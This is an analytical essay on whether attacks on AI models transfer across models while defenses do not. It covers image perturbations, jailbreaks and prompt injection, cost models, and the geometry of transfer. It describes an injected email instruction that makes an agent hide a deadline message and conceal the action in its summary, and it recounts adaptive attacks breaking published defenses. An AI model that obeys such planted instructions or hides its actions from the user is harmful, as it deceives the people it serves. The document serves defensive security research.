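# Offense-defense balance when attacks transfer across AI models but defenses do not

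## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

An attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model misinterpret the input or break the rules its developer trained it to follow. Attacks built on one model often work on others. A company usually develops a defense for its own model, and the next company has to repeat much of that work. If both observations hold, attackers can reuse the same work against many models while defenders have to protect each model separately, and the gap in effort should widen as more models come into use.

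A case from September 2026 shows attacks transferring across models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary photographs slightly, changing no color value by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. They worked out the changes on three versions of CLIP, a family of freely downloadable programs that turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers, so that an altered photograph's numbers would resemble those of a quite different picture. They sent nothing to any commercial model while doing this. They then gave one finished image to six commercial models, and all six answered as though they were looking at a market scene, the subject of the other picture. The attack worked more than half the time on each of the ten commercial systems in the study, which included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

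Here CLIP is the source model, the one the attack was developed against, and each commercial system is a target model. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target without any adaptation to it. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) built two versions of a similar image attack. One never contacts the commercial target before the final test. The other first sends the target a limited number of queries to learn which parts of the image affect its output most. Only the no-query version counts as transfer in the strict sense, since the other has to query each new target before attacking it.

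### Three kinds of attack, three places for a defense

The altered photograph is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that causes a model to make a mistake. The idea predates modern AI, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces it back through work on spam filters in 2004. Researchers have also altered physical objects, fooling a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs.

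A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For instance, a user might ask the model to play a fictional character who never refuses. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning each works for many forbidden requests. Universality is separate from transfer, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one model.

In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is the user of an AI agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as sorting mail or editing code. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads on the user's behalf. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a scenario from a public attack competition in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline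 as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

A defense for the same assistant could sit in the model, in front of it, or in the system around it. The developer could train the model on many emails with hidden instructions until it learns to ignore them. Vassilev and colleagues count this method, adversarial training, among the more durable defenses against perturbations, though it is resource-intensive and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The developer could instead place a filter in front of the model, a separate program that checks each email for text addressed to an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. With a system-level defense, the developer assumes that someone will eventually fool the model and limits the damage, for example by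 letting the assistant read mail but requiring the user's click before it changes anything.

Jailbreaks fit the last category less well because the harm lies in the answer itself. The nearest equivalent is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbroken model can provide little dangerous information.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed on the target model. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts on each of three models, then run each successful attack one more time on all three.

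| Source model | Attempts | Successes | Of these, succeed on A | Succeed on B | Succeed on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 2 |
| B (middling) | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| C (strong) | 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The attack success rates are 10% on A, 5% on B and 1% on C. The transfer rate is 2% from A to C and 70% from C to A, so transfer depends on direction. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, measure how often a successful attack works a second time. C's attacks repeat only 80% of the time on C, which makes their 60% transfer rate to B look higher. Dziemian and colleagues also found repeat rates below 100% in real data when they reran successful attacks on the same models.

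Some studies pool all the successful attacks and report one figure per target. In the example, 15 of the 160 pooled attacks succeed on C, about 9%, although C's attack success rate was 1%. The rates differ because the pool contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, including ten that had worked on C itself.

Success rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. One common problem is that studies allow different numbers of tries. If a single try works 1% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so two papers could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same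 attack on the same model.

The criteria for success also differ. Nie and colleagues counted a success when a language model scored the target's descriptions of the altered image and the intended picture as more than 0.5 similar. In the email competition, each conversation counted as an attempt, and in most scenarios an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed that it had done so. Competitors could try an attack several times before submitting it for judgment, so dividing successes by submissions instead of conversations would have roughly quadrupled the overall success rate.

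### What "offense-defense balance" measures

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978. It holds that states have more reason to strike, and more reason to fear their neighbors, when attacking is easier than defending, and that they can safely wait when defending is easier. On land the defender has usually had the advantage, and an old rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces.

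Writers on cybersecurity took over the phrase, and many of them believe that the advantage there runs the other way. They do not all mean the same thing by it. Lohn lists several meanings in use:

- stability, or how strongly the situation tempts either side to attack
- expense, where defensive spending that outruns offensive spending counts as a sign of offensive advantage
- the extent of the damage
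- the power to coerce a rival without attacking at all
- plain difficulty and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords

These meanings can give different answers, since a cheap attack may do little damage and a ruinous one may be so hard to carry out that nobody tries. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Even expense, the narrowest meaning, is hard to measure. He notes that earlier estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude.

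Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, proposes comparing the attacker's net benefit (gains minus costs) with the defender's. She argues that one can do this only for particular operations between particular adversaries. Her example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so she distrusts cost figures on their own.

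Researchers also disagree about how AI affects this balance. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think offensive uses of AI often have the advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, concludes that defenders have more to gain from automation. Both treat AI as a tool that attackers and defenders use, so their conclusions do not apply to attacks on AI models themselves without further argument.

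For attacks on models, the useful meaning of offense-defense balance compares the money, labor and computing time attackers need to succeed with what defenders need to stop them. Transfer directly affects this balance because attackers can use one piece of work against many targets. Slayton's caution still applies, since persuading a chatbot that a photograph shows a market may take very few resources and also be worth nothing to anybody.

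### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the case for a lasting attackers' advantage runs as follows.

1. An attack developed on one model often works on others.
2. A defense developed for one model does not protect others.
3. So attackers can spread the cost of one attack over many targets, while defenders pay for each model separately.
4. So attackers have a structural advantage, one that grows with the number of models in use whatever the skill of either side.

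For premise 1 to hold, the attacks that transfer have to be the ones that are easy to find. This fails in the invented table, where model A yields many attacks but almost all are useless against C, and the few that beat C work on nearly every model. An attacker targeting C then needs almost as much effort as it takes to attack C directly. Dziemian and colleagues saw this pattern among prompt injections, and they published 95 attacks on an open-weight Qwen model (one that anyone can download), none of which worked on a closed commercial model. By contrast, the image attack of Nie and colleagues transferred from free encoders to every commercial system in the study. Premise 1 may therefore be much stronger for perturbations than for prompt injections.

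Each company mostly protects its own models, and its costs do not rise because a rival releases another one, although the attacker's possible return does. The inference to step 3 overlooks this by treating "defenders" as a single party that bears all the costs. Total industry spending on defense may still grow with every new model, but that does not mean any one defender is falling behind, and economic models have to treat the two claims separately.

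Step 4 also assumes that most of an attacker's cost lies in the part that can be shared. According to Slayton, Stuxnet's main expense was instead intelligence about one particular plant, and reusable code could not have spread that expense over other targets. The competitors in the email scenario didn't have to gather equivalent information, because they could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out for each victim.

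### Three senses of "defenses do not transfer"

Premise 2 is the vaguest of the four statements, because a defense can fail to transfer in at least three senses.

A defense transfers to another model if it protects that model without being rebuilt. Adversarial training changes a model's weights, so the protection stays with that model, though another developer can reuse the method and the training examples. A filter is a separate program, so developers can put it in front of any model that takes the same kind of input. But a defense may bring its weak points to the new model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes families of defended image systems that remain sensitive to some of the same pixels, so an attacker who works on one system gets a head start on others in its family. If every developer adopted the same defense, attacks could therefore transfer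 better.

A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of image-and-text attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to the method that worked best on almost every other model, yet particularly vulnerable to a different one. This does not wholly favor the attacker, since that second method was less effective against the open models in the collection. The longer record is worse for defenders. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face, to break ten methods for detecting perturbations and, in later work, thirteen other defenses.

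**From one company to the next.** This sense concerns what companies tell each other. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, notes that firms may keep their protections proprietary while academics publish the attacks. After the email competition, the organizers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American government institutes received the full set. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of safeguards against widely available jailbreaks, found that robustness varied widely between providers. The spread would probably be narrower if companies shared good practice freely, though some providers may simply have chosen to spend less. Companies could agree to change this kind of secrecy without any technical advance.

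Some of the apparent asymmetry may also come from how researchers test. An attack paper only has to show a break on one version of one model, while a defense paper has to show protection across many models and against attackers who adapt. In Zhang's words, "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." Researchers therefore tend to count a defense as broken even if it protects four models out of five, and an attack as a success even if it works on only one of five.

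Premise 2 looks false for limits built into the system around the model, whether the model changes or the attack's wording does. An email assistant with no permission to delete mail cannot delete it, whichever model it runs on and however the injection is worded. But someone has to decide, for each application, which permissions the assistant can do without, and users lose whatever those permissions were useful for.

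## Economic models of shared attacks and separate defenses

An attacker who means to reuse an attack has two kinds of cost. Developing the attack costs a fixed sum, F, and trying it on each target costs a further c. A target here is one deployed system, such as a company's email assistant. If there are N targets, each success is worth v, and the transfer rate is t, then on average

profit = N·t·v − F − N·c

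The attack pays if this is above zero, which happens when t exceeds (F/N + c)/v.

In a hypothetical example, an attack costs $20,000 to develop and $10 per target to send, there are 200 targets, and each success brings in $500. Each target's share of the development cost is $100, so the attacker spends $110 per target and has to succeed on 22% of them to break even. At a transfer rate of 40%, the attacker takes in $40,000, spends $22,000 and keeps $18,000. At 20%, the attacker takes in $20,000 and loses $2,000.

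Whether the attack is profitable depends heavily on the number of targets. With 40 or fewer, it loses money even if it works on every one, while with 2,000, a transfer rate of 4% is enough. Each new target lowers the transfer rate an attacker needs, down to a floor of c/v, or 2% here. This arithmetic is correct, and it is the simplest version of the argument that attackers gain as more systems come into use.

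An attacker could instead spend $20,010 on a single target worth $1,000,000, perhaps the assistant of an executive who can approve payments. The attacker can then expect a profit if the chance of success is just above 2%, and at 2.5% the expected gain is about $5,000. If developers then cut transfer from 40% to 10%, the bulk attacker's $18,000 profit becomes a $12,000 loss, while the attacker with the single target still expects to make about $80,000. Cutting transfer therefore deters bulk attackers well before it deters those pursuing one valuable target.

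This understates the second attacker's difficulty, because it assumes the attacker already knows which target is rich. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) analyzes the search problem. If one potential victim in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile victims than among the rest. Herley puts the equivalent ratio for mammograms, after decades of refinement, at about 14.5. In the example above, if each target that looks rich needs its own $20,000 attack with a 2.5% chance of success, at least four in five must actually be worth the $1 million for the attacker to break even. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that attackers who put work into each victim need the victims' wealth to be both visible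 and concentrated in few hands.

### What separate and shared defenses cost

Defenders also have fixed and per-system costs. Suppose it costs $5,000 to protect one system and nobody can reuse the work. Protecting 200 systems would then cost $1,000,000. A shared filter that costs $50,000 to develop and $500 to fit to each system would cost $150,000 for all 200, or $750 each. The shared filter is cheaper for 12 or more systems.

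Even $150,000 is nearly seven times what the attacker spends, but a defense is still worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents. If each victim loses exactly what the attacker gains, then at 40% transfer one round of attacks costs the average target $200. A perfect defense at $5,000 would have to stop 25 rounds to pay for itself, and one at $750 would have to stop four.

Victims can also lose far more than attackers gain. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe WannaCry, a program that spread through Windows computers in 2017, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. If harm exceeds profit by that much, expensive defenses may be worth buying even against attackers who barely break even.

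The $150,000 figure doesn't account for the risk that anyone who finds a way around the shared filter can use it against all 200 systems. In the example, an attacker who expected to get past the filter everywhere could spend up to $98,000 on beating it without losing money, compared with at most $490 for a defense that protects only one system. A shared defense therefore has to be a good deal stronger than the separate ones it replaces, and some of the $850,000 saved should go toward strengthening it.

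### How quickly defenders repair

So far N has been the number of targets that exist, but an attacker profits only from those reached before defenders notice the attack and fix the vulnerability. Suppose the attacker reaches ten targets a day. At 40% transfer, each target yields an average of $190 after the cost of sending, so the attacker needs 106 targets, or eleven days, to recover the $20,000. If defenders repair every system within ten days, the attacker loses money even though the transfer rate has not changed. But if the attacker can automate the sending and reach all 200 targets in an afternoon, repairs only help against the next user of the same attack.

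With ordinary software, the delay usually comes from customers installing a fix rather than from makers writing it. Murphy and Stone cite a Google security team's figure that 96.9% of the flaws it reported to software makers were fixed before its deadline for publishing them. Microsoft released the relevant fix two months before the WannaCry attack began. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, heard in March 2017 of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million people. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone quote, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

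A company that runs its own AI model has an advantage because it can update the model or its filter once for every customer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that a developer can keep moderating access to a hosted model but cannot take back released weights. Open-weight models are therefore closer to the Equifax case, with thousands of separate operators who may or may not install a safer version. Some products built on hosted models are also slow to change. After Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was discovered in 2014, web server makers repaired their products quickly, but owners of industrial equipment with a built-in web server waited weeks for the manufacturer's fix, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

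Fast repair can even make it sensible to leave some weaknesses unfixed until someone exploits them. A defender who faces many possible threats and does not know which one attackers will choose can pay to block them all in advance, or can wait and fix the weaknesses that attackers use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* models this choice, and in its model letting some attacks succeed can be rational. Waiting is reasonable when an attack tricks a chatbot into misdescribing a photograph, but not when the first successful attack could make an agent empty an account.

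### Why most targets escape harm

Herley argues that the common description of computer security, in which the attacker needs one weakness and the defender has to block them all, cannot hold for two billion internet users because there are far fewer attackers than users. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) use the economics of mass attacks to explain why most users come through each year unharmed, although many neglect basic precautions. A mass attacker has to profit on average across everyone attacked, so each user's precautions lower the return, and the attacker in effect faces the sum of everybody's effort. In their example, a dog's name may occasionally be somebody's bank password, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts it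 opened were worth.

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost. Mass email fraud is scalable, but he thinks most known types of attack are not, because they require research on each victim. In the cost model, if a prompt injection attacker has to spend an extra $100 per victim to learn what an assistant does and what its user is waiting for, the break-even transfer rate rises from 22% to 42%, and the $18,000 profit at a 40% transfer rate becomes a $2,000 loss.

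Defenders can deliberately make each target take more work to attack. Modern operating systems randomize where a program's parts sit in memory, so an attack prepared on one computer needs fresh work on the next. Herley gives this as an example of turning a scalable attack into a non-scalable one. He also proposes decoys, such as fake bank accounts that use up attackers' effort. A company with many AI agents could try either idea, for example by giving each customer's agent a somewhat different filter. It would need to test whether an attack fails on the variants, and the altered photograph that fooled six different commercial models is a reason for doubt.

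These economic models apply to people who attack for money. Someone who publishes a jailbreak to become famous, or a government that wants to read a dissident's mail, does not need to break even.

The offense-defense balance also depends on what attacks cost, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to make them much cheaper. They focus on the many companies that run old software, leave security posts unfilled and install updates late. They think most of these companies have avoided serious harm because skilled attackers are scarce and had better uses for their time. AI agents could do the work that now requires skilled people at each stage of an intrusion, and amateurs could attempt attacks that used to require training. One of the two reports exploiting several serious published flaws within hours with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that current ones far surpass.

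In the cost model, if the development cost F falls from $20,000 to $2,000, the bulk attacker needs a transfer rate of only 4% to break even, and the attack that lost $2,000 at 20% transfer now makes $16,000. If a fresh attack that reliably works on its own target costs less than $490, building one for each target is profitable and transfer no longer matters. Low transfer therefore protects targets only while new attacks are expensive. Researchers have measured the computing cost of developing some attacks on models, but the labor cost is harder to estimate.

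Some evidence suggests that the change has been slow to reach ordinary cybercrime. *The Sutton effect*, a netwars column on a 2026 security-economics workshop, describes a study in which Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas looked for early effects of AI-written code on the cybercrime business and found little change. This may be because low-level crime already used a lot of automation. But the study covers an early period and concerns people who use AI as a tool, so it is weak evidence about the cost of attacking models.

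### Who has a reason to pay for defense

Even a defense that is worth its price may go unbought if the party that has to buy it does not bear the losses it would prevent. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) describes how banks in different countries handled fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and had epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security. Anderson concludes that one should expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

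AI agents fit that description closely. In the email scenario, the company that trained the model is in the best position to make it resist injections, but another company may have built the assistant and chosen its permissions, and the user is the one who misses the contract deadline. Lohn observes that in cybersecurity generally, the defender and the target are often different organizations. Jailbreaks separate the two even further, because the person harmed by a model's dangerous answer may never have used the model. Some of the attackers' apparent technical advantage could therefore be due to underspending by companies that do not bear the loss. A change in liability would reduce that part without any new defense.

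Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, asks how much effort people put into protecting something they share. In his model each party chooses a level of effort, pays for it, and receives a benefit if the system holds. He compares three ways in which separate efforts can combine, and illustrates them with a city's walls:

- Under total effort, many people build one wall and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
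- Under weakest link, each person builds a stretch, and the enemy comes over the lowest one.
- Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

In the total-effort and best-shot models, the party with the most benefit per unit of cost does all the work and the others free ride. Protection is below the level that would be best for the group, but it improves as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with low costs. In the weakest-link model, the party with the least benefit per unit of cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than the party that does the least. Protection therefore gets worse as the group grows, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs.

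Which case applies to AI models depends on the harm. If a criminal wants instructions for a weapon and several models can give them, the criminal will use the least protected one. The public's safety is then a weakest-link problem, and each careless new developer makes the public less safe, even if no attack transfers. A filter that works in front of every model is closer to a best-shot case, because one company or public institute could build it for everyone. A shared collection of known attacks is a total-effort case. Adding developers can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether defenses transfer.

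An attacker who uses a prompt injection to break into one company's assistant harms only that company's users. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, which extends Varian's work, includes a "weakest target" game of this kind, in which the attacker compromises the least protected party. Each party can divide its money between protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, and self-insurance, which reduces the loss if one does. For an email assistant, self-insurance could be a log that lets the user undo the assistant's actions. Such a log works against any attack on any model, provided the harm is reversible.

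In Varian's total-effort case, a court can get the right amount of prevention by making the party with the lowest cost of prevention pay for every failure. This generally fails in the weakest-link case, where the court has to set a standard of care and make whoever falls below it pay. Applied to dangerous capabilities, his result supports a minimum standard for every capable model over heavy liability for the largest developer alone.

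He also adds an attacker to the model. If the defender's cost is smaller relative to its potential loss than the attacker's cost is relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is smaller, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A defender with good technology can therefore still end up spending as much as it can if it guards something extremely valuable to an attacker.

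### Software monoculture and failures that coincide

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists argued that the world's dependence on Windows was itself a danger (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They attributed the rapid spread of recent worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, to the fact that nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, they wrote, but not against an attack that can also reach the spare. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of computer, much as a farmer plants more than one crop. They thought unique, valuable systems were a separate and easier problem, because a society can identify them and concentrate its defenses on them.

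The trade association that published the report had opposed Microsoft during the American antitrust case. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. Three years later, Microsoft announced that it would build some diversity into Windows itself by scrambling parts of the code. Geer told eWeek, in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), that he felt "total vindication."

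The cost model shows why people worry about concentration even if attacks rarely transfer between models. Suppose an attack works on 80% of the systems that run its source model and on 5% of all others. If half of the 200 targets run the source model, the attack works on 42.5% of them and the attacker makes $20,500. If the source model is one of ten with equal shares, the attack works on 12.5% and the attacker loses $9,500, even though nobody has built a defense.

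Geer and colleagues could assume that different brands of operating system would have different flaws, but that assumption may not hold for AI models. If an altered photograph fools models from several companies, a customer who buys from all of them has less diversity than one would expect from the number of brands, and the transfer rate measures how much less.

When a company runs two models in sequence, an attack has to get past both. If 10% of attacks get past the first model and the second independently stops 90% of those, 1% get past both. But if 60% of the attacks that beat the first model also beat the second, 6% get past both. Out of 1,000 attacks, the second model then stops 40 of the 100 that reach it instead of 90, and the company pays the same to run it. An attacker who keeps trying unrelated attacks needs about 17 attempts on average to get through, compared with 100 if the models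 failed independently. If 60% of the attacks that beat the first two models also beat a third, 3.6% would succeed, compared with 0.1% if all three failed independently.

Overlap has the opposite effect if the attacker needs to beat only one of the two models. Suppose each model lets through 10% of attacks. If failures are independent, 19% of attacks beat at least one model; if 60% of the attacks that beat one model also beat the other, 14% do. Transfer therefore weakens a defense that stacks models in layers, but for a given failure rate per model, it slightly reduces the chance that a single attack beats at least one developer's model. People who cite transfer as a reason for general alarm rarely separate these cases, and the difference matters for choosing a defense. A second layer helps most if it fails for different reasons from the model it guards, which is easier to achieve with a limit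 on permissions than with another language model.

### Whether higher spending favors attackers or defenders

The calculations so far hold each side's spending fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens if both sides keep spending more. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment an attacker needs to expect a given level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, increased spending by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

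Garfinkel and Dafoe use a wall along a border to illustrate how greater resources on both sides can favor defense. A wall along half the border is almost useless because the enemy can walk around it, while a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern frontier with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense might well have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

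In a simplified version for software, a program has 100 weaknesses. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side finds the same share. Attackers can use the weaknesses they have found that defenders have missed.

| Share each side finds | Weaknesses attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Early on, extra searching by both sides mostly turns up weaknesses that the other side doesn't know about, which helps the attacker. Later, defenders have found most of the weaknesses, so further searching leaves attackers fewer to use. Sharing attacks also changes how many weaknesses attackers can use. If attackers pool their work and find 50% of the weaknesses while each defender searches alone and finds 10%, attackers can use 45%. If defenders also pool their work and find 50%, attackers can use only 25%.

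Anderson described the early part of this curve in 2001 but drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. He imagined a program with a million bugs, a part-time attacker who finds one a year, and a government tester who works ten thousand times as many hours. By his count, the tester finds 100,000 bugs a year, so there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Under his stated assumptions, the tester would find only about 10,000, for a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.) He concluded that even a modest attacker can break anything large and complex.

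The disagreement depends on whether defenders can ever find nearly all the weaknesses. Anderson himself suggested two solutions. A single repair may remove a whole class of bugs, or engineers may make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For an AI model, the prospects look poor if one counts individual attacks, since there is no practical limit to the sentences or images someone could try. They look better if many attacks exploit a few underlying flaws that training can remove. An agent's permissions also form a list short enough for a person to read in full. Each new model partly restarts the search, so a developer that replaces its model every few months may never reach the point where spending favors defense.

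Transfer could also help defenders find vulnerabilities. If the same attacks work on many models, one company's testers will often find flaws in another company's model, so companies that share their findings could find far more flaws than they would separately.

### Quantities to measure

In the worked example with 200 targets, the attacker makes a profit of $18,000 at a transfer rate of 40%. Each row below gives the value at which one figure, with the others held fixed, would reduce that profit to zero.

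| Quantity | In the example | The attacker loses money if it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 40% | falls below 22% |
| Cost of a first success (F) | $20,000 | rises above $38,000 |
| Cost per further target (c) | $10 | rises above $100 |
| Targets reached before repair | 200 | falls to 105 or fewer |

For defenders, the shared filter remains cheaper than 200 separate defenses until the cost of fitting it to each system rises from $500 to more than $4,750.

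The figures are invented, so four quantities still need real evidence: the transfer rate, the cost of a first success, the cost of reusing a defense, and the speed of repair. The cost of a first success must include all the failed attempts before it. This cost matters most for well-defended models, because an attack found cheaply on a weak model may not transfer to them. The cost of reusing a defense includes retesting it on the new system and the useful work it blocks there. The speed of repair is measured from the first successful attack to the day the last exposed system has the fix. Only records from deployed products can show that speed, or whether anyone has yet exploited many AI systems at once for profit.

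## Mathematical arguments about transfer and the limits of defense

The cost model takes the transfer rate as given. Simple geometry shows what two AI models must have in common for that rate to be high.

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, takes a picture as a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above a threshold and "dog" if it is below. Geometrically, each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the classifier is a flat boundary with cats on one side and dogs on the other. The list of weights is a direction in this space perpendicular to the boundary, so an attacker gets the most effect for the least change by moving the picture along that direction.

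Suppose a second linear classifier does the same job with different weights, and let θ be the angle between the two weight directions. If the attacker moves a picture a distance e straight toward the first boundary, it moves only e·cos θ toward the second. If the picture starts at a distance d from the second boundary, the attack transfers when

e·cos θ > d

With d = 1 and e = 2, the cosine must exceed 0.5, so the two directions must be less than 60 degrees apart. Doubling e to 4 lowers the cosine threshold to 0.25 and raises the maximum angle to about 75 degrees, but it also makes the change to the picture easier to see.

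Two classifiers with unrelated weights would almost never be that close. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) works out the same geometry for attacks on a network's internal activations. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, and its variance is one divided by the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.01, so the attacker would need e = 100 instead of 2. Half the time, the perturbation would push the picture away from the second boundary. Under the paper's bound, the chance of a cosine as large as 0.5 in 10,000 dimensions is below 1 in 10⁵⁴².

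So if attacks transfer between two models, the models have almost certainly learned similar things. The formula doesn't measure how similar real models are. It applies exactly only to linear models, and no modern commercial model is linear.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that changes too small for people to notice made image networks misclassify pictures. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures. The paper suggested that such inputs sit in pockets of the input space that ordinary test pictures almost never reach, but this does not explain why two networks would have pockets in the same places.

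A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up. If a picture has 10,000 numbers and the weights have an average size of 1, changing every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the weighted sum by 100. Their account of transfer is essentially the derivation above: networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights lines up with another's. This explains why attacks can transfer, but not how often they do.

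In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied networks that read handwritten digits and found about 25 mutually perpendicular directions for changing an input that fooled both the source and target models. A defender who blocks one shared direction therefore leaves the attacker with about two dozen others. Two models are also more likely to share directions when each has a large set of them. But the researchers built a version of the digit task on which attacks did not transfer between linear models and slightly more complex ones. Transfer therefore depends on the data and the models, and their proofs of when it must happen cover only very simple models.

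*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why models would share directions. Pictures contain faint patterns that people do not see but that do help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that an existing network classified them as some other class, then relabeled them with that class. Almost every new label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly in a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the patterns the attack had inserted.

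On this theory, transfer is a side effect of good learning, since any model trained on similar pictures will learn the same useful patterns. Making a model ignore these patterns lowers its accuracy, which fits the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Commercial developers probably do train on similar pictures, because they draw heavily on the public web, although they rarely publish their training data. The equivalent patterns for a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences are less clear.

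Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) extended the geometry to models that are not linear in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* In such a model the most harmful direction varies from input to input. It is called the gradient, and its length measures how steeply the model's error rises. For small changes,

harm to the target ≈ e·cos θ·s

where θ is now the angle between the two models' gradients at that input and s is the steepness of the target's. With e = 2 and a cosine of 0.3, a target with steepness 1 suffers harm of 0.6, and one with steepness 3 suffers 1.8. A developer can therefore reduce transfer by making its own model less steep, without knowing which source model the attacker will use. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler, smoother source models tend to produce attacks that transfer better. Outsiders cannot compute the gradients of a closed commercial model, so they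 can test this explanation in a laboratory but cannot use it to predict whether a given attack will work on a given product.

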